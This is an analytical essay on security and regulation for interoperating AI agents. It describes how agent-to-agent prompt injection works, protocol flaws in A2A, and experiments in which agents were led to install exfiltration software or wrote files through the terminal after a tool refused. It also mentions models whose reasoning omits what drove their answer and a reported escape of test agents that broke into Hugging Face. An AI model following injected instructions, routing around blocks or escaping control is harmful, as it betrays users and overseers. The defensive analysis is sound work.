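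## Prompt injection between agents

Connecting agents also creates a security risk, which the competition argument does not account for. Agent-to-agent prompt injection is prompt injection that arrives in a message, description or result sent by another agent. An attacker's agent can contact its target directly instead of waiting for it to visit a web page containing the injection, and the target is designed to act on requests.

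### How an instruction passes between agents

In the Lisbon trip, hostile text could reach agent A by four routes:

- A booking agent's Agent Card can include an instruction to choose that agent, which takes effect before agent A has sent anyone any work.
- An outside agent can send agent A a task message that looks like routine business, such as confirming a reservation, with one harmful step among the harmless ones.
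- The booking agent can return a real flight as its result, plus a note telling agent A to forward the traveller's recent emails to secure the fare.
- Any of this text can end up in agent A's memory, or in a history that several agents share, and influence a task weeks later.

An agent can pass on a prompt injection without being malicious. Suppose provider B's agent searches a hundred hotel pages and summarises one that contains an injection. The summary may repeat the injected instruction, and provider A's agent then receives it from a business partner instead of an unknown website.

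### Why a verified sender isn't enough

A correctly signed card can still be deceptive, and the signature doesn't show that provider B still controls its computers. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues consider attackers who register a new domain and attackers who take over a legitimate provider's domain. They regard takeover as more serious because the attacker inherits the trust that others place in the provider, including its position on any approved list.

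Checking permissions doesn't solve the problem either. The booking agent can't open the traveller's email, but it can obtain the contents if it gets agent A, which has access, to send them. Every permission check passes, because agent A is allowed to read the email and to write to the booking agent. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (Han, 2026) cites work by Kim and colleagues in which an outside agent used only the meaning of its messages to get another agent's internal MCP tools to perform sensitive operations, without breaking any protocol rule.

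### Attacks that A2A's rules allow

The 11 flaws that Lotfi and colleagues found in A2A persist even when companies switch on every optional safeguard, including signed cards. Their method, A2ABreak, used language models to break the specification into 929 statements. From these it built a map of an interaction's 37 possible states and the 76 moves between them, then searched the map for harmful sequences and found 17 candidates. An automated check rejected one, and the researchers threw out five more, four because an existing rule prevented them and one because it was a duplicate, which left the 11 flaws. A model given only the specification proposed nine attacks, and the same check rejected all of them.

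One flaw lets an outsider inject text into someone else's conversation. A2A lets an agent keep a running history, called a context, across several tasks. Each task belongs to whoever created it, but a context has no owner. If another customer's agent learns the identifier of the context for the traveller's trip, it can start its own task there, and the booking agent's reply may reveal what she has approved so far. The other agent's messages also stay in the history, where the booking agent will read them the next time she asks for something. Tying each context to its creator would fix this.

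Another flaw exposes login credentials. If an agent further down the chain needs a credential, the request reaches the traveller with no record of which agent made it, so it looks like a request from her own assistant. A dishonest agent in the middle can keep the credential she supplies and reuse it. Lotfi and colleagues propose a signed record of the whole chain, and credentials that only the intended agent can use. They reported both flaws to the A2A maintainers, who are working with them on changes to the specification.

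The researchers formally modeled three of the flaws, including these two, and confirmed that each attack works under the current rules and fails with the remedy in place. They didn't attack running agents, so their results don't show how often such attacks would succeed. A careful company can also check who owns a context even if A2A doesn't require it.

### How a card can influence the choice of agent

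Two people independently read all 310 public Agent Cards that Guirao Aguilera and colleagues had found. They settled on 282 harmless cards, 27 suspicious ones and one malicious one. The malicious card, for a cryptocurrency analysis agent called Einstein, stated that Einstein "should be the top recommendation" for certain requests, which is closer to pushy advertising than to theft. This rate is a poor guide to what a busy market would contain, since attackers have little to gain from so few public agents.

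An agent card can sway a model's choice of agent without containing any instruction. In *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*, Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o and a Gemini model 106 requests for plane tickets and a set of cards to choose from. When two cards differed mainly in how positive their descriptions sounded, the models chose the more positive one about 98% of the time. When one card repeated its description three times, they chose it 89.6% of the time. A filter that looks for hidden commands would not have flagged either of the preferred cards. The models tested are old, and current ones may be harder to sway.

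### What happened when agents accepted hostile tasks

Han ran 900 attacks on agents that accept tasks over A2A. In each, another agent with a valid login tried to get the target to install a program that would send files back to the attacker. Once the program is running, the attacker no longer needs the target's cooperation. Han combined five recent Chinese models with three "front ends" (the software that surrounds the model): Hermes, OpenClaw and Claude Code. Each of the 15 combinations faced three versions of the attack, 20 times each.

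| Outcome | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The model refused, or did only the harmless part | 50.1% |
| The model started the harmful part and then stopped | 13.8% |
| The model complied, but the front end blocked it | 9.1% |
| The attack succeeded | 27.0% |

With the same five models behind each front end, attacks succeeded 12% of the time against Hermes, 24% against OpenClaw and 45% against Claude Code. Hermes adds a warning that the sender is untrusted to every A2A message. OpenClaw only labels the message as having come over A2A, and Claude Code, which has no built-in A2A support, adds nothing.

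Han tested whether the warning explained the difference by replacing it with a neutral label in one combination, Hermes with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. An attack that had failed all 20 times with the warning then succeeded 12 times out of 20. Warnings also worked against other attack routes. A malicious tool that Hermes had already installed succeeded in 95% of runs without a warning and in none with one. Planting the memory of an earlier successful attack raised the success rate from zero to 35%, and a warning on memory entries brought it back to zero.

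These effects are large for a defence that needs so few resources, but Han chose the combination because it showed the biggest gap between front ends. Zero successes in 20 runs is also compatible with a true success rate as high as 16%, using the 95% interval Han applies elsewhere.

The overall figure of 27% isn't an estimate of real-world risk. Han designed the attacks to produce a range of outcomes, not to succeed as often as possible, and unlike a real attacker's, they couldn't adapt to the target's replies. But the targets let any caller with a valid login ask for anything, which a sensible company wouldn't.

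### Attacks that cross protocols

Agent A might receive a message over A2A and respond by calling its calendar through MCP. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) compares these two protocols with two others, ANP and Agora, and finds that all four make different assumptions about whom to trust and how to check. Combining them therefore allows downgrade attacks, which force a connection to use its weakest available protection, and relay attacks, which move a message from a system that doesn't trust it to one that does. The paper recommends that any bridge between protocols preserve information about who sent a message, what the sender may do, and where the content came from.

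Data can also leak in the other direction, from a private tool into a message to an outside party. *Public-Sharing Labels and Verbatim Field Egress in an MCP-to-A2A Agent Configuration* (2026) tests this by tracking fields from a local MCP result into a message for a remote A2A agent, with the data labelled either "confidential" or "public". An earlier test, MCPHunt, had followed data only from one MCP server to another. The 2026 paper also quotes a draft submitted to the IETF, which warns that defences designed for one protocol at a time don't stop attacks that move between protocols. A regulator enforcing a mandate could therefore certify an A2A connection as secure and still miss what happens once the text reaches agent A's other tools.

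### What newer models do

*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) showed that an injected prompt could copy itself from agent to agent. In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (2025), Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov got teams of agents based on GPT-4o to run an attacker's code in 58% to 90% of trials, depending on the software that coordinated the team. Their attacks could work even when each agent would have refused on its own. Both papers tested models that are now several generations old.

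AI companies now publish the results of prompt injection tests in their system cards, the reports that accompany new models. VentureBeat and the security vendor SuperAlign give figures from Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, and Digital Applied (2026) gives figures from the June card for Claude Fable 5.

| Model | What the agent was doing | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding with terminal tools, 200 attempts | 0% |
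| Claude Opus 4.6 | Controlling a screen, one attempt, no added safeguards | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Controlling a screen, 200 attempts, no added safeguards | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Controlling a screen, 200 attempts, with safeguards | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, against attacks that adapt | 2.09% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, against attacks that adapt | 0.41% |

Opus 4.8's coding figure is higher than Opus 4.6's, probably because the test was harder, not because the model is weaker. Anthropic also reported in June that Claude Mythos 5, built on the same model as Fable 5, had the best result so far on a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan.

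Models are generally becoming more resistant to prompt injection, but the trend isn't uniform. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test reported. However, it was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions, and in agent tests without production safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model tested. That is a concern for agents that take on work from others, because a hostile task can look like an ordinary request with nothing hidden in it.

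OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 show a similar gap. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that few attacks worked when the attacker typed them into the chat, but more worked when they arrived through tools and outside content, which is also how messages from other agents arrive.

None of these companies' figures measures what happens when agents from different providers exchange tasks. Han's experiment comes closest, and it used other models.

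### From success rates to exposure

Suppose 1% of outside agents are hostile, each hostile agent makes one attempt per contact, and 1% of attempts succeed. The chance of compromise in a single contact is then 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. The chance of at least one compromise in *n* contacts is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^*n*, which is about 1% for 100 contacts and 9.5% for 1,000.

| Success rate per attempt | 100 contacts | 1,000 contacts | 10,000 contacts |
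|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 17.8% | 16% | 83% | Almost 100% |

The calculation assumes that the agent meets others at random, that the two rates stay constant and that contacts are independent. Each assumption can be wrong. An agent that uses the same ten suppliers all year has far fewer chances to meet an attacker than one that finds a new supplier for every task. Attackers also learn, so the success rate can rise until somebody fixes the weakness.

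The Opus 4.6 figures show that attempts aren't independent. If each attempt against its screen control independently had a 17.8% chance of success, at least one in 200 would almost certainly succeed, but that happened only 78.6% of the time. Some situations seem to resist repeated attacks while others fail quickly. The table therefore overstates the danger from an attacker who keeps trying the same thing. Across many users, the same dependence increases the danger. An attack that works on one copy of an assistant will probably work on the others, so a million people could lose money on the same afternoon.

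Compromised agents can also attack others. An injection keeps spreading when each compromised agent compromises more than one other on average. Suppose a compromised agent contacts 20 others and 3% of those contacts succeed. It compromises 0.6 agents on average, and the outbreak dies out after reaching about 2.5 agents in total, including the first. If each agent has 40 contacts instead, the average is 1.2 and the outbreak keeps growing. Doubling the number of connections can therefore turn a small incident into a large one, even if each attempt is no more likely to succeed.

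There is little evidence that injections spread this way among current models. To spread by itself, an instruction must still work on the next model after each model rewords it. In a single case with a small, old model, Qiao and colleagues put several agents in a group chat and got one of them to reveal a secret, but the other two didn't repeat it. An attacker who has installed a program on the target's computer, as in Han's experiment, may not need the instruction to copy itself, since the program could send the next messages.

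### Defences and what they cost

Signed cards are cheap and stop impostors from posing as provider B. A company can also have a separate model check each card for deceptive claims before its agent reads it. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues tested nine models as checkers on 60 harmless real cards and 600 altered versions of them. GPT-5.5 did best, catching 97.0% of the altered cards and wrongly flagging one harmless card. On a separate set of 260 invented hostile cards, the models' detection rates ranged from 25.8% to 92.3%. Two providers could therefore both claim to screen cards and give their users very different protection.

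False alarms would be a bigger problem than it appears from these figures. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 cards are hostile. GPT-5.5 would catch 97 of them but also flag about 168 honest ones, so most of its flags would be false alarms. Its false-alarm rate on the harmless public cards was higher, at 5.0%, and at that rate it would flag about 500 honest cards. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught every suspicious or malicious public card but also flagged 45.7% of the harmless ones. A small company like provider B could lose a lot of business to such a filter without learning why.

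Separating data from instructions is a more direct defence against injection. Han's warnings do this weakly, since the model can still ignore them. A stronger version limits the airline's agent to fixed fields, such as flight number, departure time and price, and uses ordinary code to discard everything else. This would block an instruction to forward emails, though not a false price. It is also less flexible, since the airline would need a field for telling the traveller that she can change flights free of charge if her dinner runs late.

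Even a warning label may make agents refuse some honest work. All of Han's 1,000 runs, including the follow-up tests, were attacks, so they don't measure how often this would happen. Under a mandate, if a provider labeled outside agents, but not its own, as untrusted, competitors could also make a legal complaint of unequal treatment, and the provider would have to show that the label was necessary.

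Least privilege means giving an agent only the access that its task requires. An agent making a booking for Wednesday, for example, needs that day's calendar but doesn't need a year of email. A provider can also separate the model that reads outsiders' messages from the one that can open private files, which makes a confused deputy less likely. But people want assistants that notice things unprompted, such as a flight number in an old email, and such assistants need broad access all the time.

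Partial restrictions can also fail. When a front end blocked a harmful action in Han's tests, the model often tried to achieve the same result another way. In Hermes, for instance, the model wrote a file through the terminal after the file-writing tool refused. A restriction works only if it covers every such route. One OpenClaw combination apparently covered them all, since the attack failed in all 20 runs even though the model went along with it each time.

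Finally, an agent can ask the user before it pays or shares a document, so that a person checks the actions where mistakes can do serious harm. But the traveller has to understand the question, and the login flaw that Lotfi and colleagues found would stop her from knowing who was asking. People also stop reading prompts when they get too many. Asking only about large payments and sensitive data would help, but a thief could then take many small amounts.

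### Would a mandate make users less safe?

The risks of an interoperability mandate should be compared with the risks users would face without one. More connections mean more contact with attackers, but that alone is not enough reason to reject a mandate.

Agents already read the open web, where anyone can plant an injection. Suppose agent A has 1,000 contacts a year with web pages and emails, at the rates in the first example, and a mandate adds 100 contacts with outside agents at the same rates. The yearly chance of compromise would rise slightly, from 9.5% to 10.4%, and most of the risk would still come from web pages and emails.

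A mandate might also make some interactions safer by replacing screen control with documented interfaces. An agent that controls a screen sees everything on the page, including advertisements and strangers' reviews, while a documented interface can return only the fields the task needs. The Opus 4.6 results are consistent with this, since no attacks succeeded through terminal tools and many did through the screen. But the comparison isn't clean, because coding in a terminal is a different task from booking a hotel.

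If moving from screens to interfaces cut the success rate of each attempted attack from 17.8% to 1%, an agent could have five times as many contacts and still be safer. Over a year, its chance of being compromised would fall from 83% with 1,000 contacts at the higher rate to 39% with 5,000 contacts at the lower rate. But if interfaces between agents let 27% of attacks through, as Han's test agents did, the move would make the agent less safe even with no extra contacts. Nobody has measured the rate for a well-designed interface between strangers' agents, and whether the move makes agents safer depends far more on that rate than on the number of connections.

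The effect on security also depends on the kind of mandate. Platform access has the best chance of improving security, because it can replace screen control with an interface designed for agents. Device access adds few new attackers but raises the damage each one can do. An assistant that can listen through the microphone and operate other apps is a more valuable target than one that only answers questions. Once more companies can use those functions, some users will choose an assistant that is easier to fool than Gemini. Without the mandate, they might have installed the same assistant anyway, but an attacker who fooled it would have had less access to exploit.

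An agent-to-agent duty carries the most risk, because it could change which agents connect as well as how many. Companies that connect voluntarily can start with partners they know, few of whom are likely to be hostile. If a right of access raised the hostile share from 1% to 3%, the effect on the chance of compromise would be nearly the same as tripling the number of contacts. Agent A could still choose which booking agent to hire, but it might have to accept messages from agents it would never have chosen. Han's attacker had a valid login to the target from the start. Today the target's owner decides who gets a login. Under a duty to accept other companies' tasks, an attacker could claim one by meeting the law's conditions for access.

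## Safety conditions: who may refuse an agent

Somebody has to decide whether an agent meets the conditions for access. The phone maker or platform usually knows more about the risks than a regulator does, but it also gains the most from a refusal, because it can cite safety as a reason to exclude a competitor. Asking about its motives doesn't help much, because they can be mixed. Amazon gave both security and commercial reasons when it blocked Muse, and it may well have meant both.

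### The integrity exception

For device access, the integrity exception in Article 6(7) of the DMA lets a gatekeeper restrict outside software to protect the integrity of its operating system, virtual assistant, or other hardware and software features. The restriction must be "strictly necessary", so the gatekeeper can't use it if a milder one would work. It must also be proportionate, so the gatekeeper can't shut out a competitor over a small risk. Because the gatekeeper has to justify the restriction, a competitor doesn't need to prove its product harmless before getting access.

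The Commission read the exception narrowly in March 2025, when it told Apple how to open iOS to other companies' connected devices, such as headphones and watches. Wolters Kluwer quotes the main passages. The Commission concluded from the DMA's drafting history that lawmakers had considered and rejected cybersecurity and data protection as grounds for restricting access, leaving integrity as the only ground. It also said Apple couldn't justify a restriction "by the mere fact that third parties are not the gatekeeper", because trust is a subjective judgement that nobody outside Apple could check, and that Apple couldn't examine applicants one by one to decide who should benefit.

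That reasoning works for headphones, which do the same thing whatever their owner listens to, but an AI assistant's behaviour depends on what it reads. A hostile email can make an assistant from an honest company follow an attacker's instructions.

### Certification on Android

The April 2026 draft for Android stayed close to the Apple decision. The European Commission's *Consultation on the proposed measures for interoperability with Google Android* (2026) described equal access for all apps, with no extra settings or friction. The draft allowed some vetting. According to Apple (2026), which objected to the draft and has the same legal duty as a gatekeeper, only neutral third parties could have done the vetting. They would have had to treat Google's own apps the same way and could have vetted only apps from the Google Play Store.

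The final decision gives Google a much larger role by letting it reserve five of the 11 features for certified assistants: centralised access to app data, context-aware intelligence, structured integration, screen automation and system integration. Wolters Kluwer points out that these are almost exactly the features with the most competitive value, because they let an assistant learn about its user and act. An attacker would want them for the same reason.

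To qualify, an assistant needs "advanced reasoning capabilities" that let it act on what the user wants, and it must be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks". Its developer must track new AI vulnerabilities and have procedures for monitoring how well the assistant resists them. Google can't add commercial requirements.

Google must publish draft terms for consultation by February 1, 2027, and final terms by May 1, when it must also start taking applications. According to the European Commission, independent certifiers will work alongside Google, and each assessment may take no more than four weeks. The first certificates could therefore arrive about two months before the August deadline for the features. Google approves the certifiers, can revoke certificates and appoints the body that hears appeals. It can also temporarily suspend a certified assistant if it has "a consistent body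 of evidence" of practices that can cause serious and immediate harm to users.

An uncertified assistant can receive the live feed from the microphone, camera, screen and speakers on the same consent terms as Google's own services, because the feed isn't one of the five restricted features. This is odd, because a hijacked assistant that can only watch and listen can still pass on a private conversation, even though it can't empty a bank account. Google could presumably invoke the general integrity exception, but it would have to justify doing so.

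Wolters Kluwer's main criticism is that the Commission has given Google the discretion it took away from Apple. Google will interpret vague conditions, apply them to its own competitors and judge whether the evidence justifies suspending those competitors. Because "adequately hardened" has no agreed measure, supervising Google will require slow human review. Wolters Kluwer also notes that Google's existing tools for disabling harmful apps have a record of false alarms.

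There is also a decent case for the change. The requirement for reasoning ability addresses a real worry in Apple's response, that a simple game could request control of other apps, though it looks strange as a safety condition. Broad wording about hardening lets certifiers tighten the standard as attacks improve, whereas a fixed list of attacks would soon be out of date. The change also conflicts less with the Apple decision than it first appears to, because an attacker who hijacks an assistant that controls other apps has in effect broken into the phone, which is an integrity problem on any reading. Conditions about a developer's reputation are harder to justify on integrity grounds, and Apple can now ask why it may not impose them too.

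Some check clearly seems necessary before an assistant gets these five features. The weakest part of the scheme is that a rejected competitor has to appeal to a body Google appointed.

### Registration and refusal under the AI AGENT Act

Under the June draft of the U.S. Senate bill, an agent's provider must register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and may do so by attesting to its own compliance. The FTC, or a certifier it recognises, then has 180 days to evaluate the registration. Certifiers must publish their standards and reassess agents periodically. No single agent provider or large platform may own a certifier or supply most of its revenue. A certified agent is presumed to meet its legal duties, which include reasonable security, unless evidence shows otherwise.

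Each large platform must also set privacy and security standards for agents, to the extent reasonably needed to address a threat, and file them with the FTC, which publishes them. If it refuses an agent under those standards, it must report its reasons to the FTC and tell the provider why the agent failed. The provider then gets time to fix the problem and can appeal to the FTC. The reports are public, except for personal and commercially sensitive details.

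Wolters Kluwer criticises the Android decision using an old distinction from political science. In "police patrol" oversight, a regulator looks for violations, while "fire alarm" oversight lets outsiders see what a company is doing and complain. The Android decision relies more on patrols. The bill's published refusals would work as a fire alarm, because a start-up refused by a shop could check whether the shop had treated others the same way.

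### One weak agent in both systems

Suppose researchers have shown that a hidden instruction in a calendar invitation makes agent A forward its user's email in 5% of attempts. Provider A is honest, knows about the flaw and is working on a fix. On Android, its application might go like this:

1. Provider A applies on May 3, 2027, to Google or to a certifier that Google has approved.
2. The certifier has until May 31 to decide whether agent A is adequately hardened. The answer depends on terms that Google has yet to publish. A 1% limit on successful attacks would exclude agent A, but a rule that developers must have a procedure for finding and fixing weaknesses might not.
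3. If the certifier says no, provider A can appeal. From August, agent A can still use the six unrestricted features. A hostile message couldn't use screen automation to make it operate the traveller's banking app, but could make it send out what it sees or hears.
4. If the certifier says yes and the researchers publish their finding later, Google's power of suspension fits badly. It covers a company that engages in harmful practices, and provider A has only made a mistake. Google would probably have to revoke the certificate instead.

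Suppose the bill has become law and the traveller appoints agent A to manage her account with a large US online shop.

1. Provider A registers by attesting that agent A is reasonably secure. The draft requires registration before access but doesn't clearly require a finished evaluation, so agent A may be able to start work months before anybody independent looks at it.
2. The shop learns of the flaw. It may exclude an agent that "repeatedly facilitates fraudulent or malicious activity", but nobody has yet used the flaw to rob a customer. The shop therefore has to rely on its filed security standards. If they don't cover prompt injection, it would have to change them first.
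3. The shop blocks agent A, reports its reasons to the FTC and notifies provider A.
4. Provider A has 14 days to meet the standard, a number that the draft puts in brackets because it isn't final. The shop can keep agent A out during that time. The draft doesn't explain what happens if the fix takes longer.
5. Provider A can appeal, and the FTC may restore access if the refusal was arbitrary, capricious or unsupported by what the shop submitted. A 5% success rate would probably be support enough, even if the shop's own assistant is no better. The draft sets no deadline for the FTC's decision.

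Android's system checks agents before giving them access, so it is better at keeping a weak agent away from dangerous functions. The American system is better at exposing dishonest refusals, but it may let a weak agent in before anyone has tested it. It could also produce a different security standard for every large platform, so agent A might pass on one and fail on another. A large company can afford to meet thirty sets of rules, but a firm the size of provider B may not. A single Android certificate would at least cover every Android phone in the EU.

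### Whether deep access endangers users

Google still thinks the Android decision goes too far. MLex's *Google warns of privacy threats in EU's move* (2026) summarises an August blog post in which Google warned of fraud, malware and privacy breaches. Google wants itself and handset makers to control vetting, certification and enforcement for access to microphones, cameras, screens and device controls. The decision already gives Google much of this control for five features. The warning is more convincing for the microphone and camera, which outside assistants can use without a certificate.

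*The DMA Compliance Trap* (Năsulea and Năsulea, 2026), a briefing for the free-market think-tank network EPICENTER, argues that the DMA contradicts the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets EU security requirements for hardware and software. The Act embodies the principle of least privilege, while the DMA demands access equal to Gemini's, and the briefing calls the two irreconcilable. That overstates the problem, because least privilege allows a product the access its job requires. If Gemini needs to read the screen to do its job, a competing assistant with the same job needs to read it too. The two conflict only over apps that don't need the access, such as the game in Apple's example.

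The briefing, published in April before the Commission's draft, proposed giving everyone basic access and reserving deep access for services with a security certificate under the Cyber Resilience Act. The final decision has a similar structure, but Google's programme issues the certificate. A certificate based on public law would have been harder for Google to bend in its own favour. Năsulea and Năsulea also worry that the decision will stay fixed while assistants become more autonomous. The certification terms can change, but changing the list of restricted features requires a new decision.

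ACT, a trade association for app developers, objected to the draft measure on centralised access to app data. It feared that a banking or social media app could read data a health tracker had stored on the phone, and that users would have to vet security themselves. The final version addresses most of this objection. It covers only data that both the app and the user have chosen to share with assistants, and Google can require a certificate first.

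The Commission replies more broadly that users decide which assistants to install and what each may do, and that existing law still applies, including the Cyber Resilience Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law.

Consent is the weakest of these protections. Apple cites a survey by Wu and colleagues of how 205 people granted permissions to AI agents. Ninety percent gave some access that the task didn't need. When an agent wrongly claimed to need certain data, 78.2% handed it over. Apple has an obvious interest in the subject, but it didn't run the survey, and the result is plausible given how readily people accept cookie notices. Consent also covers only the person who gives it, so a friend who texts the traveller about an illness hasn't agreed to let agent A read the message.

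The GDPR and the Cyber Resilience Act do more, though mostly in other ways. Regulators can punish provider A under the GDPR for misusing email, but only after the harm, and the threat of punishment won't deter a thief who hijacks agent A. The Cyber Resilience Act is meant to prevent harm, but its main duties, as adopted in 2024, start on December 11, 2027, four months after Google has to open the features.

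### The gatekeeper's own agent

These objections imply that the operating system's owner is the safe choice. Signal, the encrypted messaging app, has warned about agents regardless of who makes them. Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, argued at the SXSW conference in March 2025 that an agent able to arrange an evening out would need something close to full control of a phone, including the browser, payment card, calendar and messages. Signal's encryption protects messages in transit between phones, but it can't hide them from software that reads the recipient's screen. Apple makes the same technical point against outside assistants, and the point applies equally to Gemini.

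Signal has already acted against an operating-system maker. In May 2025, it began blocking screenshots of its Windows app by default to keep messages out of Recall, a Microsoft feature that regularly saves images of the screen.

One test of whether a safety rule is a pretext is whether the gatekeeper's own agent has to obey it. Apple rejects this test for vetting, calling equal treatment a "false equivalence" because the platform's owner continuously audits its own software and answers for the whole system. Apple is right that Google can inspect Gemini's code and usually can't inspect the code of a competitor's agent. But prompt injection exploits how a model responds to text, and reading the code won't reveal much about that. For this risk, Google has no good reason to exempt Gemini from the tests it sets for others. The final conditions have to be non-discriminatory, so a competitor could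 argue that Gemini must meet them too.

Apple proposes instead that outside assistants send requests to a "trusted OS agent" rather than get direct access. If agent A needed the traveller's flight number, it would ask the phone's own agent, which would search her email and return only the number. This would improve her privacy, because agent A would never see the rest of her inbox. But the phone's agent would still have to read any hostile email, so the injection risk would move from agent A to the phone's agent. The phone's agent would also see what users of competing assistants ask for, and decide how well to answer.

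### Whether a test can certify resistance to injection

A rule that assistants must be "adequately hardened" works only if someone can measure how hardened they are. Hansen (2025), testifying to the US Congress for Google, said the company had trained Gemini on realistic attacks generated by automated testers. Google also recommends several layers of protection, including checks on the model's inputs and outputs. Even so, Hansen called defence against injections hidden in outside content an "ongoing process" that needs continuous testing. Since Google can't call Gemini's defences finished, a certifier is very unlikely to be able to establish in four weeks that a start-up's assistant is adequately hardened.

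A clean test result also doesn't rule out successful attacks. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The table shows the remaining risk for an agent with 1,000 outside contacts a year, if 1% of them are hostile and each hostile contact makes one attempt.

| Attempts, all unsuccessful | Highest success rate the test leaves plausible | Yearly chance of compromise at that rate |
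|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 26% |
| 300 | 1% | 9.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% |

Software can easily run 3,000 attempts, so the number of trials isn't the main obstacle. These figures hold only for attacks like those tested, and real attackers study what failed and try something else.

A certificate also covers only one version of one agent. Han found that the same models resisted attacks very differently depending on the software around them, so a certifier has to test the whole agent, and a new model or new instructions can change the result. Requiring a new four-week assessment for every update would keep certified assistants behind Gemini, unless Gemini's updates had to be assessed too. But if updates needed no assessment, the certificate would soon describe an outdated version.

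Certifiers can more reliably check how much damage a successful prompt injection could do. They can test whether a spending cap holds, whether the agent asks before sharing a document, and whether it can get into banking apps. They can also check how quickly a provider has fixed flaws that researchers reported.

Comparing an agent's resistance to attacks with Gemini's would be fairer than setting a fixed pass mark. A certifier could run the same secret set of attacks against agent A and Gemini, and refuse agent A only if it did clearly worse. An independent body would have to hold the attacks, because Google could otherwise train Gemini on them. The comparison would stop Google from demanding more of its competitors than of itself, but if Gemini were easy to fool, the test would admit other assistants that were just as easy to fool.

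## Accountability when several providers' agents share a task

Even an agent that passes every test will sometimes make an expensive mistake. If agents from three companies shared the task, the user has to find out which one made the mistake and who owes her for the loss.

Suppose the traveller lets agent A spend up to €1,500 on a late flight to Lisbon. She asks for one she can cancel, because Wednesday's dinner may move. Agent A asks provider B's booking agent, which asks the airline's agent (provider C). The airline's agent offers a seat for €1,200, "refundable under the fare rules". The booking agent shortens this to "refundable", and agent A pays. The fare rules allow a refund only if the airline cancels the flight. The dinner moves, the traveller asks for her money back, and the airline refuses. The EU's 14-day right to cancel an online purchase doesn't cover flights.

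Her complaint raises questions of identity (whose software sent each message), delegation (what she had authorised each agent to do) and liability (who bears the loss). Answering one doesn't settle the others. The airline could know that agent A made the booking and that she had authorised it to buy a ticket, and still owe her €1,200 because the airline's own agent misdescribed the fare.

### What each company's records would show

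Assume that every company keeps a full log of its own agent's work.

| Whose records | What they would show | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Provider A | The traveller's request, the booking agent's offer and the payment | The airline's original wording |
| Provider B | Agent A's request, the airline's reply and the shortened version | The traveller's own words, unless agent A passed them on |
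| The airline | The booking agent's request, its own agent's reply and the sale | What the traveller was told before she paid |
| Her bank | The amount, the payee and how the payment was approved | The terms of the ticket |

Provider A's log contains the word "refundable" but not where it came from. From provider A's records alone, no investigator could tell whether the false claim started with the booking agent or whether the booking agent faithfully passed on a lie from the airline's agent. Provider B's log would show which happened, but provider B has an interest in the outcome and could have edited the log.

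None of the logs would show for certain why a model acted as it did. Provider A can save the reasoning its model wrote before paying, but that text may leave out the reason the model paid. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to test questions. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time. Newer models may disclose more of their reasons, but a court would still be unwise to treat such text as a reliable account of why a model acted.

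### Agent identifiers

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose an identifier for each running instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. Anyone dealing with the instance could use the identifier to look up its safety certificates, its past incidents or the person to contact if it malfunctions. They compare it to an aircraft identifier, which picks out a particular Boeing 747 and links it to what people know about other 747s.

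With an instance identifier, provider B could tell which of the thousands of running copies of its agent handled the traveller's flight. That would matter if an attacker had hijacked only one copy, or if the copies were running different versions. The identifier wouldn't show that the copy behaved well, and anyone who stole the secret key behind it could impersonate the agent.

Identifiers are also least useful against agents that try to avoid detection. On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, announced that a swarm of AI agents had broken into its systems. Five days later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, OpenAI reported that the agents were its own and had escaped from a test. An identifier would have shortened the search for their operator only if the agents had presented it while breaking in. A mandate can help by making access conditional on an identifier.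 Pattison and colleagues would have agents identify both their purpose and the person who authorised them, and the U.S. Senate discussion draft of the AI AGENT Act would direct NIST to find or write standards for verifying an agent's identity and registration.

### Signed and limited delegation

An identifier says nothing about whether the traveller agreed to anything. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, by South, Marro and colleagues (2025), fills that gap by extending OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, two login standards that A2A already supports. Their design uses three signed tokens. One identifies the user and another identifies the agent. The third, the delegation token, links the two and sets out what the agent may do. A simplified one for the Lisbon trip might contain this:

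```json
{
  "user": "(reference to the traveller's token)",
  "agent": "(reference to agent A's token)",
  "task": "Buy one flight to Lisbon on Wednesday",
  "maxPriceEUR": 1500,
  "refundableOnly": true,
  "mayDelegate": ["search"],
  "expires": "Wednesday 18:00"
}
```

When agent A delegates to the booking agent, it can pass on a narrower credential that permits searching but not buying. Engineers can design such credentials so that each holder can add restrictions but not remove them. The airline then verifies the chain of signatures back to the traveller, which it can't do under A2A alone.

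The credential would not have saved her €1,200, because ordinary code in agent A would have matched `refundableOnly` to an offer marked "refundable" and allowed the payment. But the credential would prove afterwards that she had asked for a refundable ticket, so provider A couldn't argue that she had been happy with any fare. South and colleagues want software to turn a user's ordinary words into fixed permissions like these. That step can fail too, because she said "that I can cancel" and somebody has to decide whether a voucher counts.

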